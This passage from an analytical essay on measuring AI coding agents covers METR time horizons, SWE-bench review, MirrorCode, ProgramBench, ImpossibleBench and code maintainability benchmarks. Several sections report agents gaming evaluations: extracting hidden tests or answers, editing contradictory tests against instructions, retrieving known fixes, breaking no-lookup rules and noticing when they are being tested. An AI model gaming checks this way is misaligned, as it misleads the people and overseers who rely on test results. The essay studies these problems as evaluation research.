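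The maintainers could reject a patch for three main reasons: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to fix the issue properly. Only the last two are faults in what the program does, so the rejection of about half of all passing patches doesn't mean that half contain bugs. But the rejections weren't only about minor matters of style. METR also counted every patch that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human fixes met, and the agents' scores were again about half their test scores. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but more of its passing patches also failed to fix the issue properly. The improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

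The same study included a small check on whether the tests are too strict. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found a patch worth merging for only one issue. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which examined whether tests for the hardest quarter of the problems could reject a correct solution. METR looked at whether the tests had actually rejected a good patch, and most failing patches may have been bad anyway.

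METR's study compares agents' first drafts with people's final versions. The agents had one attempt and never heard the reviewers' comments, while the 47 human fixes had already been through review and revision. An agent can fix a problem with naming or layout in minutes once somebody points it out, and METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing code that maintainers would accept. But the study also helped the agents in one way, because maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask for.

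An earlier METR study, from 2025, was much smaller, with 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the code. Its tasks were far larger, with human solutions averaging more than 500 lines. METR reports a substantial drop in performance when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The two studies are too different to show a trend, and the newest model in either is from September 2025.

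### How METR fits a time horizon

A SWE-bench score depends on how hard the benchmark's problems are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, proposed human working time as a scale that could be used beyond a single benchmark. The researchers paid experts to do software tasks, timed them, and had models attempt the same tasks. At the time, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, meaning they were predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that took the experts that long. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

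The method is described in more detail in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The current suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and the agent attempts each one six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

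*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

When *t* equals *h*, this gives one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives 0.8.

There is some evidence that the estimates are stable. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January and recalculated the horizons of 14 models, and the new figures generally fell within the old margins of error. But the estimates depend heavily on how the work is graded. When METR applied a similar method to its maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes by SWE-bench's tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' judgments. Both figures are rough, because few SWE-bench problems are very short or very long.

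A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people. It isn't how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish faster than people. An agent with that horizon has about an even chance of success across two-hour tasks as a group, but its chances on individual tasks vary. GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

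This matters to anyone who hopes to get reliability by retrying. If every task had a 50% chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one success on 98% of tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, and a 50% chance per attempt on the mixed third, six attempts would solve only about 66%, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks it always fails. Someone who knew which tasks it always solves could rely on it completely for those, but the time horizon doesn't identify them.

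### From 50% to 99%

Few employers would accept a 50% success rate from a programmer, so the success rate used to measure a time horizon matters a great deal. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. At 80%, the horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, less than a fifth as long.

Extending the same curve gives the task length at which the success rate would be 99%. The formula makes the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal to (*h*/*t*)^*b*. At 80% the odds are 4. With *h* at 960 minutes and *t* at 186, 4 = 5.16^*b*, so *b* is about 0.845. At 99% the odds are 99, so 960/*t* must be 99^(1/0.845), or about 230, and *t* is roughly four minutes.

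| Success rate | Length of task on the curve | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | METR's lower bound |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | 71 minutes | extrapolation |
| 99% | 4 minutes | extrapolation |
| 99.9% | 16 seconds | extrapolation |

The last three rows are illustrative calculations that assume the curve is accurate, not measurements. The 99% and 99.9% rows lie well outside the range that METR's data support. All three are also very sensitive to the starting figures, and METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this suite. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% figure stayed the same, the curve would be flatter and the 99% horizon would drop to 50 seconds. Doubling the 50% horizon would therefore make the model appear less reliable on short tasks, purely because of the shape of the curve.

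METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, for good reasons. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and any broken task could distort the result. If one task in a hundred has a test that nobody can pass, even a perfect agent scores 99%, and at least 16 in a hundred SWE-bench Verified tasks were flawed. Showing a failure rate below 1% also takes about 300 independent runs without a failure. METR has roughly 1,000 runs per model, but they consist of six attempts at each task, spread over tasks of every length.

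The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects the true horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If that is right, a 99% horizon of four minutes would pass an hour after four doublings, though it would still measure the agent rather than the software it writes.

### An agent that cheats

All of these figures depend on the assumption that a pass means the agent did the task. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, before its release and found more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same harness (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes hid code that revealed the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

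METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

All three rows use the same runs, but the largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest. METR doesn't regard any of the estimates as a robust measure of the model's ability. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, which is evidence against the 270-hour estimate. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

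Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The remaining runs may also be unrepresentative if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting cheats as failures can understate ability, since a model that found a shortcut might have managed without it, but it is the right choice for someone deciding whether to trust agent-written code. A program that passes its tests because the agent found the answers is worse than one that fails them, because failed tests at least show that something is wrong.

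The result also depends on how many cheats METR caught. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which people then review, but any cheating they miss counts as success. Cheating rates can also vary with the wording of the instructions. Above all, the case shows that tests stay hidden only if the harness prevents the agent from accessing them. This matters even more when hidden tests are the main evidence that a whole program works.

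### Longer tasks and ordinary work

On 20 November 2026, METR replaced its chart with results from a new set of tasks, which includes much longer tasks than before and some that call for judgment. The report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50% horizon, like METR's earlier headline figures, the models would be as likely to fail a task of that length as to finish it.

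Progress was much weaker on work that no automatic test could mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Designing evaluations is a different skill from programming, but software projects need it too, because somebody has to decide what a program should do and which tests would show that it does.

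OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Results varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

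A logistic curve through the two October figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. Two points are very little to fit a curve to, and OpenAI's success rates are estimates. The human times also aren't comparable, because METR times skilled people who are new to a project. Someone who already knew the code would finish sooner, so a week on METR's scale may be only a few days' work for them. That could explain part of the nearly twentyfold gap, but hardly all of it.

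The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap discredits the well-known time-horizon charts. He calculates that METR-style estimates at 80% success are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. He attributes this to benchmark tasks, which tend to be tidier than real work because a machine has to be able to mark them. METR also describes its own tasks as cleaner than most jobs. Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is not the length of job an agent can take over at work. His exact multiples are less certain, because they compare different tasks timed in different ways and the METR-style estimates rely partly on extrapolation. OpenAI's data also show rapid improvement, with success on the longer tasks nearly tripling in seven months.

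## Rebuilding whole programs against tests the agent cannot see

A typical SWE-bench problem takes a few lines of code to fix, in a project that people have already designed. To test whether agents can write a large working program, researchers can withhold an existing program's source code and have an agent write a replacement from scratch. They score the replacement on hidden tests, using the original program to supply the correct answers.

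Two benchmarks from 2026 follow this design: MirrorCode, by Epoch AI and METR, and ProgramBench, by researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard. Claude Opus 4.7 led on both at release. It scored 56% on MirrorCode, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task*, but 0% on ProgramBench, like every other model tested.

### What the agent gets

Both benchmarks use command-line programs, which take typed instructions and return text or files. The agent gets the documentation and can run the original program on any input, but it can't read the program's code or access the internet.

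Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 programs, including Unix utilities, programming-language interpreters, and tools for compression and cryptography. One of them, the configuration language Pkl, has 61,000 lines, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests from the original test suite, real data and suggestions by language models. The agent can run some of these as it works, but on average 34% are hidden.

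*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 programs, including the video converter FFmpeg and the database SQLite. They range from 212 lines to 2.7 million, with a median of 8,635. All 248,853 tests are hidden from the agent being tested. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests by reading the source code, trying varied inputs on the original program and recording what the program did. It also measured which lines of the program the tests reached, and wrote more tests for the lines they missed. The team then threw out any test that the original program didn't pass every time or that a dummy program could pass.

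| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can run | about two thirds | none |
| Attempts per task | 3 | 1 |
| Limits on each attempt | 10 billion tokens, 7 days | 1,000 steps, 6 hours |
| Pass mark | every test | every test |
| Best score at release | 56% | 0% (3.0% if 95% of tests is enough) |

The limits and attempts given for MirrorCode apply to its public leaderboard, which uses only the 15 larger programs. Epoch AI warns that leaderboard scores aren't directly comparable with those in the MirrorCode paper, which covered all 25 programs under different limits.

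### gotree, from task to result

gotree is a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code in the language Go. An agent asked to rebuild it starts with the documentation, some example inputs and a copy of the program that it can run but not open. It has to work out what each command does, including how it words its error messages, because the tests compare the output with the original's character by character. It also has to design the new program, since there is no old code to translate. As it works, it can check its code against the visible tests as often as it likes.

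When the agent submits its program, the harness moves the code to a separate environment without the original gotree, so the agent can't pass off the original as its own work. The harness then runs the visible and hidden tests and compares the outputs.

Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild gotree. Epoch AI estimates that the same job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one on a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI presents gotree as a task that Opus 4.7 solved, but admits in a footnote that it didn't solve it by the benchmark's own rule.

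Larger programs cost much more. One attempt at one of the biggest ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. But progress has been fast. The benchmark's makers, quoted by Clark, estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar.

### Every test or most of them

The pass mark determines whether gotree counts as a success, and it can also change which of two agents looks better. Suppose two agents each rebuild five programs, and each program has 1,000 hidden tests.

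| Hidden tests passed | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Program 2 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Program 3 | 980 | 700 |
| Program 4 | 950 | 600 |
| Program 5 | 600 | 500 |
| **Programs with every test passed** | 20% | 40% |
| **Programs with at least 95% passed** | 80% | 40% |
| **Average share of tests passed** | 90.6% | 76% |

Agent B wins if only perfect programs count, and agent A wins by either of the other measures. A company that wants to use the programs unchanged might prefer B, while one with engineers to finish the work would probably prefer A.

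Requiring a program to pass every test sets a higher bar for programs with more tests. If a rebuilt program had a 99.9% chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, it would pass all 224 tests in ProgramBench's smallest suite 80% of the time. It would pass the median suite of 770 tests 46% of the time, and the largest, with 14,645, less than once in two million attempts. Real tests aren't independent, because one fault often causes many failures, so the true effect is smaller. But an all-or-nothing score still reflects the size of the test suite as well as the quality of the program.

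Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how much of a program works, and that one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. If 950 tests cover simple options and 50 cover saving a file, a program that can't save anything can still score 95%. A commenter on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, an essay criticizing the benchmark, wanted to see the full distribution of results instead of a count of those above a threshold. The full distribution would be the most useful thing to report, ideally with the failures sorted by how much they matter to users.

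Scores near a threshold are also unreliable when each task is attempted only once. Cheng (2026), in *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1*, reports that repeated runs of one model scored from 81% to 99% on one task and from 0% to 34% on another. The result for the whole benchmark is more reliable. Opus 4.7 wrote no perfect program in 200 attempts, which by the rule of three puts its success rate on tasks like these below about 1.5%.

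### Why the same model scored 56% and 0%

Program size can't be the main reason for the difference. Half of ProgramBench's programs are shorter than 8,635 lines, which is a little over half the length of gotree. *SpecFirst* (2026), which uses the same 200 tasks, lists 28 of them as easy, and no model solved any of those. The pass mark can't explain the difference either, because Opus 4.7 would pass only six of the 200 tasks if the mark were lowered to 95%.

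Effort and feedback are more likely explanations. Opus 4.7's runs cost an average of $3.81 per ProgramBench task, compared with $251 on gotree. Across all nine models, agents submitted their work on their own in 98.1% of attempts, well before they ran out of time or steps. GPT 5.4 typically used 17 commands and wrote nearly all its code in one go.

Yang and colleagues infer that the limits didn't hold the models back. That is true of the limits themselves, but an agent may stop early because it doesn't know anything is wrong. On MirrorCode, the agent can see from a failing visible test that it hasn't finished, while on ProgramBench it has to think of the right input, run it through both programs and notice the difference. A good test of this explanation would be to give agents a third of ProgramBench's tests and MirrorCode's budget, and measure how far the scores rise.

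Both results therefore describe a model in a particular harness. The ProgramBench result is also out of date, since the interviewer in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks John Yang ProgramBench* mentions that a GPT model scored above zero the week after launch. Scores for some newer models need careful reading. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, meaning that it refused prompts or passed them to the less capable Opus 4.8, so a score listed for Fable 5 may belong to Opus 4.8.

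### The gap between visible and hidden tests

If an agent can run some tests but not others, the difference between its pass rates on the two sets measures how closely it has fitted the code to the tests it could see. Suppose a program has 1,000 tests, and 340 of them are hidden at random. The agent's version passes all 660 visible tests but only 306 of the hidden ones, or 90%. Chance can't explain why all 34 failures are among the hidden tests, so the visible score overstates how well the program works by about ten percentage points.

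The hidden tests need to be drawn at random because otherwise they may be harder than the visible ones. Anthropic's C compiler did much worse on random programs than on the test suites its agents could run, but part of that gap may be because the random programs were unusual.

A gap can arise without cheating, because anyone who fixes each failing test in turn will score better on those tests than on new ones. Deliberate cheating is harder to measure, because a researcher usually can't tell from a passing program whether the agent solved the problem or worked around it.

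*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) got around this by using tests that contradict the specification. For example, the specification for the date parser described earlier requires it to accept 29/02/2000. If someone changes a test to require an error for that date, a correct parser fails, and an agent can pass only by violating the specification.

Zhong and colleagues altered tests for 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 103 short programming puzzles. They made two versions of each task, one with a single expected answer changed and one with an added test that contradicted an existing one. For the SWE-bench problems, they checked that the original human fix failed the altered tests. Agents could read and edit the tests, but were instructed not to edit them and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong.

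GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer, though only 2.9% of the equivalent puzzles. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, the three models below all passed about half:

| Model | Strict instructions | Looser instructions | Strict, with a way to ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | small effect |
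| o3 | 49% | not given | 12% |

Some agents changed the tests, while others wrote code that gave the expected answers only in the specific situation being tested. Claude models mostly changed the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

Instructions made a large difference on the puzzles. With the loosest wording, which told agents to pass all the tests, GPT-5 and o3 both passed more than 85% of the puzzles with contradictory tests. They were partly doing as they were told, but the rate stayed above 85% when Zhong and colleagues removed that demand. It fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3 only when the instructions told agents to stop if a test was wrong. On the longer SWE-bench tasks, changing the wording helped much less. An option to end the attempt and flag the task for a person did work there, at least for OpenAI's models.

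Hiding the tests cut the rate almost to zero, but it also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks. That is a good reason to let agents learn from some tests and also score them on others, as MirrorCode does.

These rates show what agents did when correct code couldn't pass the tests. This also happens in real projects, because programmers sometimes write wrong tests. But most tests agree with the specification, so the rates don't measure the share of ordinary agent-written code that is fitted to its tests.

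Reading the code does not reliably catch cheating. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models review successful attempts in *ImpossibleBench*, the reviewers caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on puzzles but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case they missed, an agent had justified breaking the specification as "backward compatibility". In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that hidden tests caught very little that a reviewing model missed, but they used short puzzles, where the *ImpossibleBench* reviewers also did well. Hidden tests should matter more for programs that are too long to review properly.

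### Looking up the answer

The models in ImpossibleBench all date from 2025. Evidence on newer models mainly concerns a different shortcut, in which the agent finds an existing solution. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit at Cursor of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of its successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working one out. Scores dropped sharply once Cursor sealed the projects' histories and restricted internet access. Another agent did the auditing, so the 63% is less certain than a human count would be.

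Newer models may also be more likely to notice that they are being tested. Snorkel AI (2026), which runs its own benchmark, found signs of this in 49% of Claude Fable 5's attempts, compared with 16.7% for Opus 4.8 and 2% for GPT-5.5. Attempts with these signs also tended to include a search for ready-made solutions. The percentages are rough because they come from only 50 tasks, and noticing a test is not in itself cheating. But if models work differently when they suspect a test, benchmark scores are less reliable predictors of how they behave in real work.

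Yang and colleagues gave four ProgramBench agents internet access but forbade them to look up the original code. Reviewing models flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks for breaking the rules, 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's, 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 1% of GPT 5 mini's, nearly all for looking up source code. The nine reviewers disagreed on at least 40% of tasks for the first three models, often about whether reading the code of a supporting library counted. The team stopped trying to enforce the rules and cut off internet access. Snorkel AI notes that the ProgramBench team later reported agents gaming the benchmark even without it.

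Epoch AI tested MirrorCode's defences against cheating by telling agents to cheat. None succeeded in the current version, but a more capable agent might find a way that these missed.

### Programs the model may remember

No harness can stop a model from using what it learned in training. The programs in both benchmarks are open source, so a model may have been trained on the code it is supposed to reinvent.

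Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. This is good evidence that the agents weren't simply reproducing memorised code. As Epoch AI acknowledges, it doesn't show how much memorisation helped, because a model may have memorised a program's design even if it can't reproduce the text.

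Yang and colleagues had agents write in a different language from the original. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the rest barely changed. The two Claude models may have done worse because they had relied on remembered code, or only because the new language suited the task less well. A model that scores the same could still be relying on memory, because it can translate remembered code. Lattner thought Claude had done this with LLVM and GCC.

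The cleanest test would use unpublished programs, such as a company's internal tools. That code can't be in a model's training data, though similar programs may be.

### A specification that answers every question

An agent on either benchmark can run the original program on any input and immediately see exactly what the output should be. Yang and colleagues compare this to a developer questioning a product manager. But product managers contradict themselves, change their minds and sometimes don't know the answer, and neither benchmark tests how agents cope with that. The results therefore apply best to jobs like Bun's port, though Bun's agents also had the source code.

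In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a METR employee wrote that the MirrorCode tasks had turned out less representative of other work than METR's existing tasks, and that agents seemed to have solved part of the set before it was finished.

A specification can also be complete but contain behavior the agent can't find. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* gives the example of seqtk, a tool for processing genetic sequences. The essay says the hidden tests use two commands that are missing from the documentation given to the agent. The agent could run those commands if it knew their names, but it has no reasonable way to discover them. Yang and colleagues had audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented command, so one of the two accounts must be wrong about seqtk.

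If the essay is right, the strict pass mark makes the fault much worse. An agent could do everything asked of it and still score zero on seqtk, while one that had memorized the source code could pass. The benchmark would then reward memorization, which it was designed to exclude. One such task hardly explains 200 failures, but it is a reason to publish which tests every model fails.

A fairer general complaint in the comments on the same essay is that ProgramBench has no human results. Nobody knows how many of the tasks a good programmer would complete perfectly without seeing the tests, so we can't say how far a score of 0% is below what a person would get.

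### Blind spots that hidden tests share

Hidden tests can't reveal faults in code they don't run. MirrorCode's hidden tests come from the same sources as its visible ones, so both will miss any feature that the original developers never tested and that no real data or language model happened to exercise.

In a sample of 100 programs, ProgramBench's tests ran 79.7% of the lines of code on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. But coverage was much lower for some large programs: 61.6% for PHP, 46.7% for FFmpeg and 13% for Doxygen, which produces documentation from source code. An agent could leave out a feature that depends on the untested half of FFmpeg without failing any test.

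A test can also run a line without checking it properly. Testing the faulty date parser with the year 1900 runs the leap-year rule and gets the right answer, because 1900 wasn't a leap year. Only a year such as 2000 exposes the fault.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ProgramBench's tests, and Claude models took the top three places. Their scores may be too high because, as with Bun's reviewing agents, the model that wrote the tests may overlook the same cases as the models that wrote the programs. Yang and colleagues could check this by having another company's model write a second set of tests for a few programs and seeing whether the ranking changes.

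Neither set of tests measures speed or memory use, so a rebuilt program could pass every test and still be far too slow to use, like the version of SQLite that Anthropic's compiler built.

ProgramBench's test writer chose inputs to reach as much of the code as possible rather than to match real use, so even a perfect score doesn't show how often a program would fail in real use. Measuring that would take fairly little effort: collect commands that people actually type, run a few thousand of them through both the original program and the rebuilt one after the agent has finished, and count the differences.

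## Code that agents must keep changing

MirrorCode and ProgramBench score a program once, when the agent submits it. Most software that people depend on keeps changing for years, as users ask for features and the software it relies on changes. Maintainability is how easily and safely someone can make such changes. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that maintenance accounts for 60% to 80% of software's lifetime cost.

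A program that passes every test today can still be unreliable as a product, because each change can break something that worked. Late in the work on Anthropic's compiler, new features often broke existing ones.

### An assumption that no test states

Suppose a booking program stores dates as text with the year first, such as 2026-03-09. To find the next booking, it sorts the dates alphabetically, which in this format also puts them in chronological order. The programmer never wrote down that the sort depends on the format. The only test of the feature uses bookings on 3, 9 and 21 March.

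Someone then asks an agent to switch the program to British dates, and the agent changes the stored text to 09/03/2026. The test still passes because its dates all fall within one month, so they sort correctly. But a booking on 1 December now comes before one on 9 March, and the program reminds customers about the wrong appointment.

The agent could have prevented this by checking every place that uses the stored dates. That is easy if one function compares all the dates, and much harder if a dozen functions each sort them in their own way. The structure of the code therefore affects its reliability, even though users never see that structure.

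Small risks also add up. If each change has a 2% chance of breaking something unnoticed, the chance of at least one such fault after 50 changes is 64%.

### An optional token in CCMenu

In *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, Erik Doernenburg (2026) describes having agents add GitLab support to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows whether automated software builds have succeeded. CCMenu already worked with GitHub, a similar code-hosting service.

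CCMenu can send GitHub an access token, a kind of password, but needs one only for private information. The existing code marks the token as optional, so the compiler forces programmers to handle a missing token. The agent's GitLab functions wrongly required a token, so the next piece of code, which called them, wouldn't compile. Doernenburg pasted the error message into Windsurf, a coding tool running Claude Sonnet 3.5. Windsurf changed the calling code to pass an empty piece of text whenever there was no token.

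That compiled and more or less worked, but the program now had two ways to represent a missing token. Later code that checks only whether a token exists will treat the empty text as a real token, and CCMenu could then send GitLab a meaningless password. The proper fix was to mark the token as optional by adding one question mark in each of the new functions.

Doernenburg also had to stop an agent from adding a cache that the program didn't need. Agents repeated the code for building web addresses in several places, often leaving out an option that CCMenu uses for testing. He calls his account an anecdote, and he chose the examples. He found that Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 needed less correction than the older setup, and he now uses it regularly. But the case shows that an agent can deliver a working feature and still leave the code worse, which wouldn't show up in a test score.

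### Agents extending their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when agents must keep extending code they designed themselves. It has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages, or checkpoints, for a total of 196. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and three more languages. An agent that builds Python into every part of its first version must rewrite much of it to support the other languages.

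At each checkpoint the agent gets the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. The requirements describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the design. It cannot see any of the tests. Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none completed a whole problem without failing a test. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%).

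Results got worse as the programs grew. Agents passed all the core tests, which cover behaviour that the requirements spell out, 64.6% of the time at the first checkpoint and 35.5% at the last. They passed all of a checkpoint's new tests much less often, and that rate fell from about 26% to under 7%, judging by the ratios that Orlanski and colleagues report. The average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold. Orlanski and colleagues also cite a benchmark now called *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which chains agents' work across 98 milestones. Pass rates there fell from 80% to 38%.

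The decline in SlopCodeBench doesn't prove that bad code caused the later failures. The last requirements may be harder than the first, and an agent that crashes partway through a problem scores zero on the rest. To separate these causes, someone would have to give agents the same late requirement with a clean version of the earlier code.

### Measuring the disorder

Orlanski and colleagues measured the code as well as its behaviour. Their measure of erosion is based on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of decision points in it. They multiply each function's complexity by the square root of its length in lines to get its mass. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

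For example, a program might have nine functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each, and one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines. Each of the nine has a mass of 3 × √16 = 12, for a total of 108, and the larger function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. The program's erosion is 200/308, or 65%. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match known patterns of wasteful code.

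Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one of the worst cases, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a 38-line main function that grew to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, and the function's complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard Python library to read the user's options, while the last read seven options by hand, with a nearly identical pair of branches for each. *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a post about tests on the same benchmark, also describes agents copying and pasting code instead of reorganising it.

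For a human comparison, the researchers measured 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 34%, compared with 68% for the agents, and verbosity averaged 19%, compared with 44%. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects for which they could measure a trend.

They also report that erosion grew about five times as fast per step in agents' code as in human code, but the steps aren't equivalent. An agent's step is a checkpoint that adds major features to a small program, whereas a human step runs from one sampled commit to the next, often in a large project that changes little in between.

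The gap between agents and people partly reflects the agents' instructions. Their standard prompt told them to write a program that met the specification and added, "That is all you need to do." With a prompt that warned against oversized functions, heavy nesting and other bad habits, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, well below the human average. But the better prompts mostly lowered the initial erosion, which usually still rose from there. Only GPT-5.4 wrote cleaner code at the end than at the start.

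Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard has results for newer models:

| Code | Checkpoints with every test passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, standard prompt | 14.8% | 49% | 32% | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5, prompt against bad habits | 9.2% | 21% | 21% | $1.68 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 70% | 35% | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 12.8% | 50% | 24% | $4.17 |
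| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16.3% | 56% | 16% | $3.87 |
| Human projects | not tested | 34% | 19% | not given |

GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.5 is three checkpoints, which could easily be chance. Astra's code has much less duplication and waste than GPT-5.5's, but no less erosion. The leaderboard gives averages over whole runs, so it can't show whether newer models' code deteriorates more slowly. It also doesn't list the prompt used in each run, and the prompt can matter more than the model.

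### Maintaining other people's projects

SWE-CI starts from human code instead. Chen and colleagues took 100 pairs of versions from 68 open-source Python projects. On average, the two versions were 233 days and 71 commits apart. Agents had to change the older version until it passed the newer one's tests. The published release now has 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

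In each round, one agent read the failing tests and wrote up to five requirements, and another changed the code to meet them. The agents could read the tests but were told not to run them. The harness ran the tests after each round, for at most 20 rounds.

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight companies, and most completed fewer than half of the tasks. Most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing a regression, and only two Claude Opus models did so on more than half. Even a low failure rate per round can produce such results. An agent that breaks something in 6.7% of rounds has only a 25% chance of getting through 20 rounds without a regression.

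It is less clear whether regressions became more frequent as the work went on. They did for 12 of the 20 models, but if there were no trend, 12 or more would show an increase by chance about a quarter of the time.

Newer models scored higher than older ones from the same company in every case. The score is based on how far each version of the code has moved from the original code's test results towards the target's, with more weight on later rounds. If the original code passes 60 tests and the target passes 100, a version that passes 80 scores 0.5. Chen and colleagues treat this as a measure of maintainability, but a model that is better at programming would also score higher, even if its code were no easier to change.

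Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the human version on the tasks that the agents completed. All 20 models did worse than humans on the maintainability index, a composite score that reflects complexity, though 15 did better on naming and layout. The agents also changed fewer lines. Chen and colleagues suggest that people used the extra lines to improve the structure. People may instead have written some of those lines to handle things that no test covered, since they weren't aiming only to pass the tests.

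### The same change on human and agent code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares agent and human code as starting points for further changes, which SlopCodeBench does not do. The researchers took 1,377 problems from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and removed the contents of the functions each problem concerned. An agent rewrote those functions, and the researchers kept the result only if it passed the tests of existing behaviour without already solving the problem. The same model then tried to solve the problem twice, once starting from the agent's functions and once from the original human ones.

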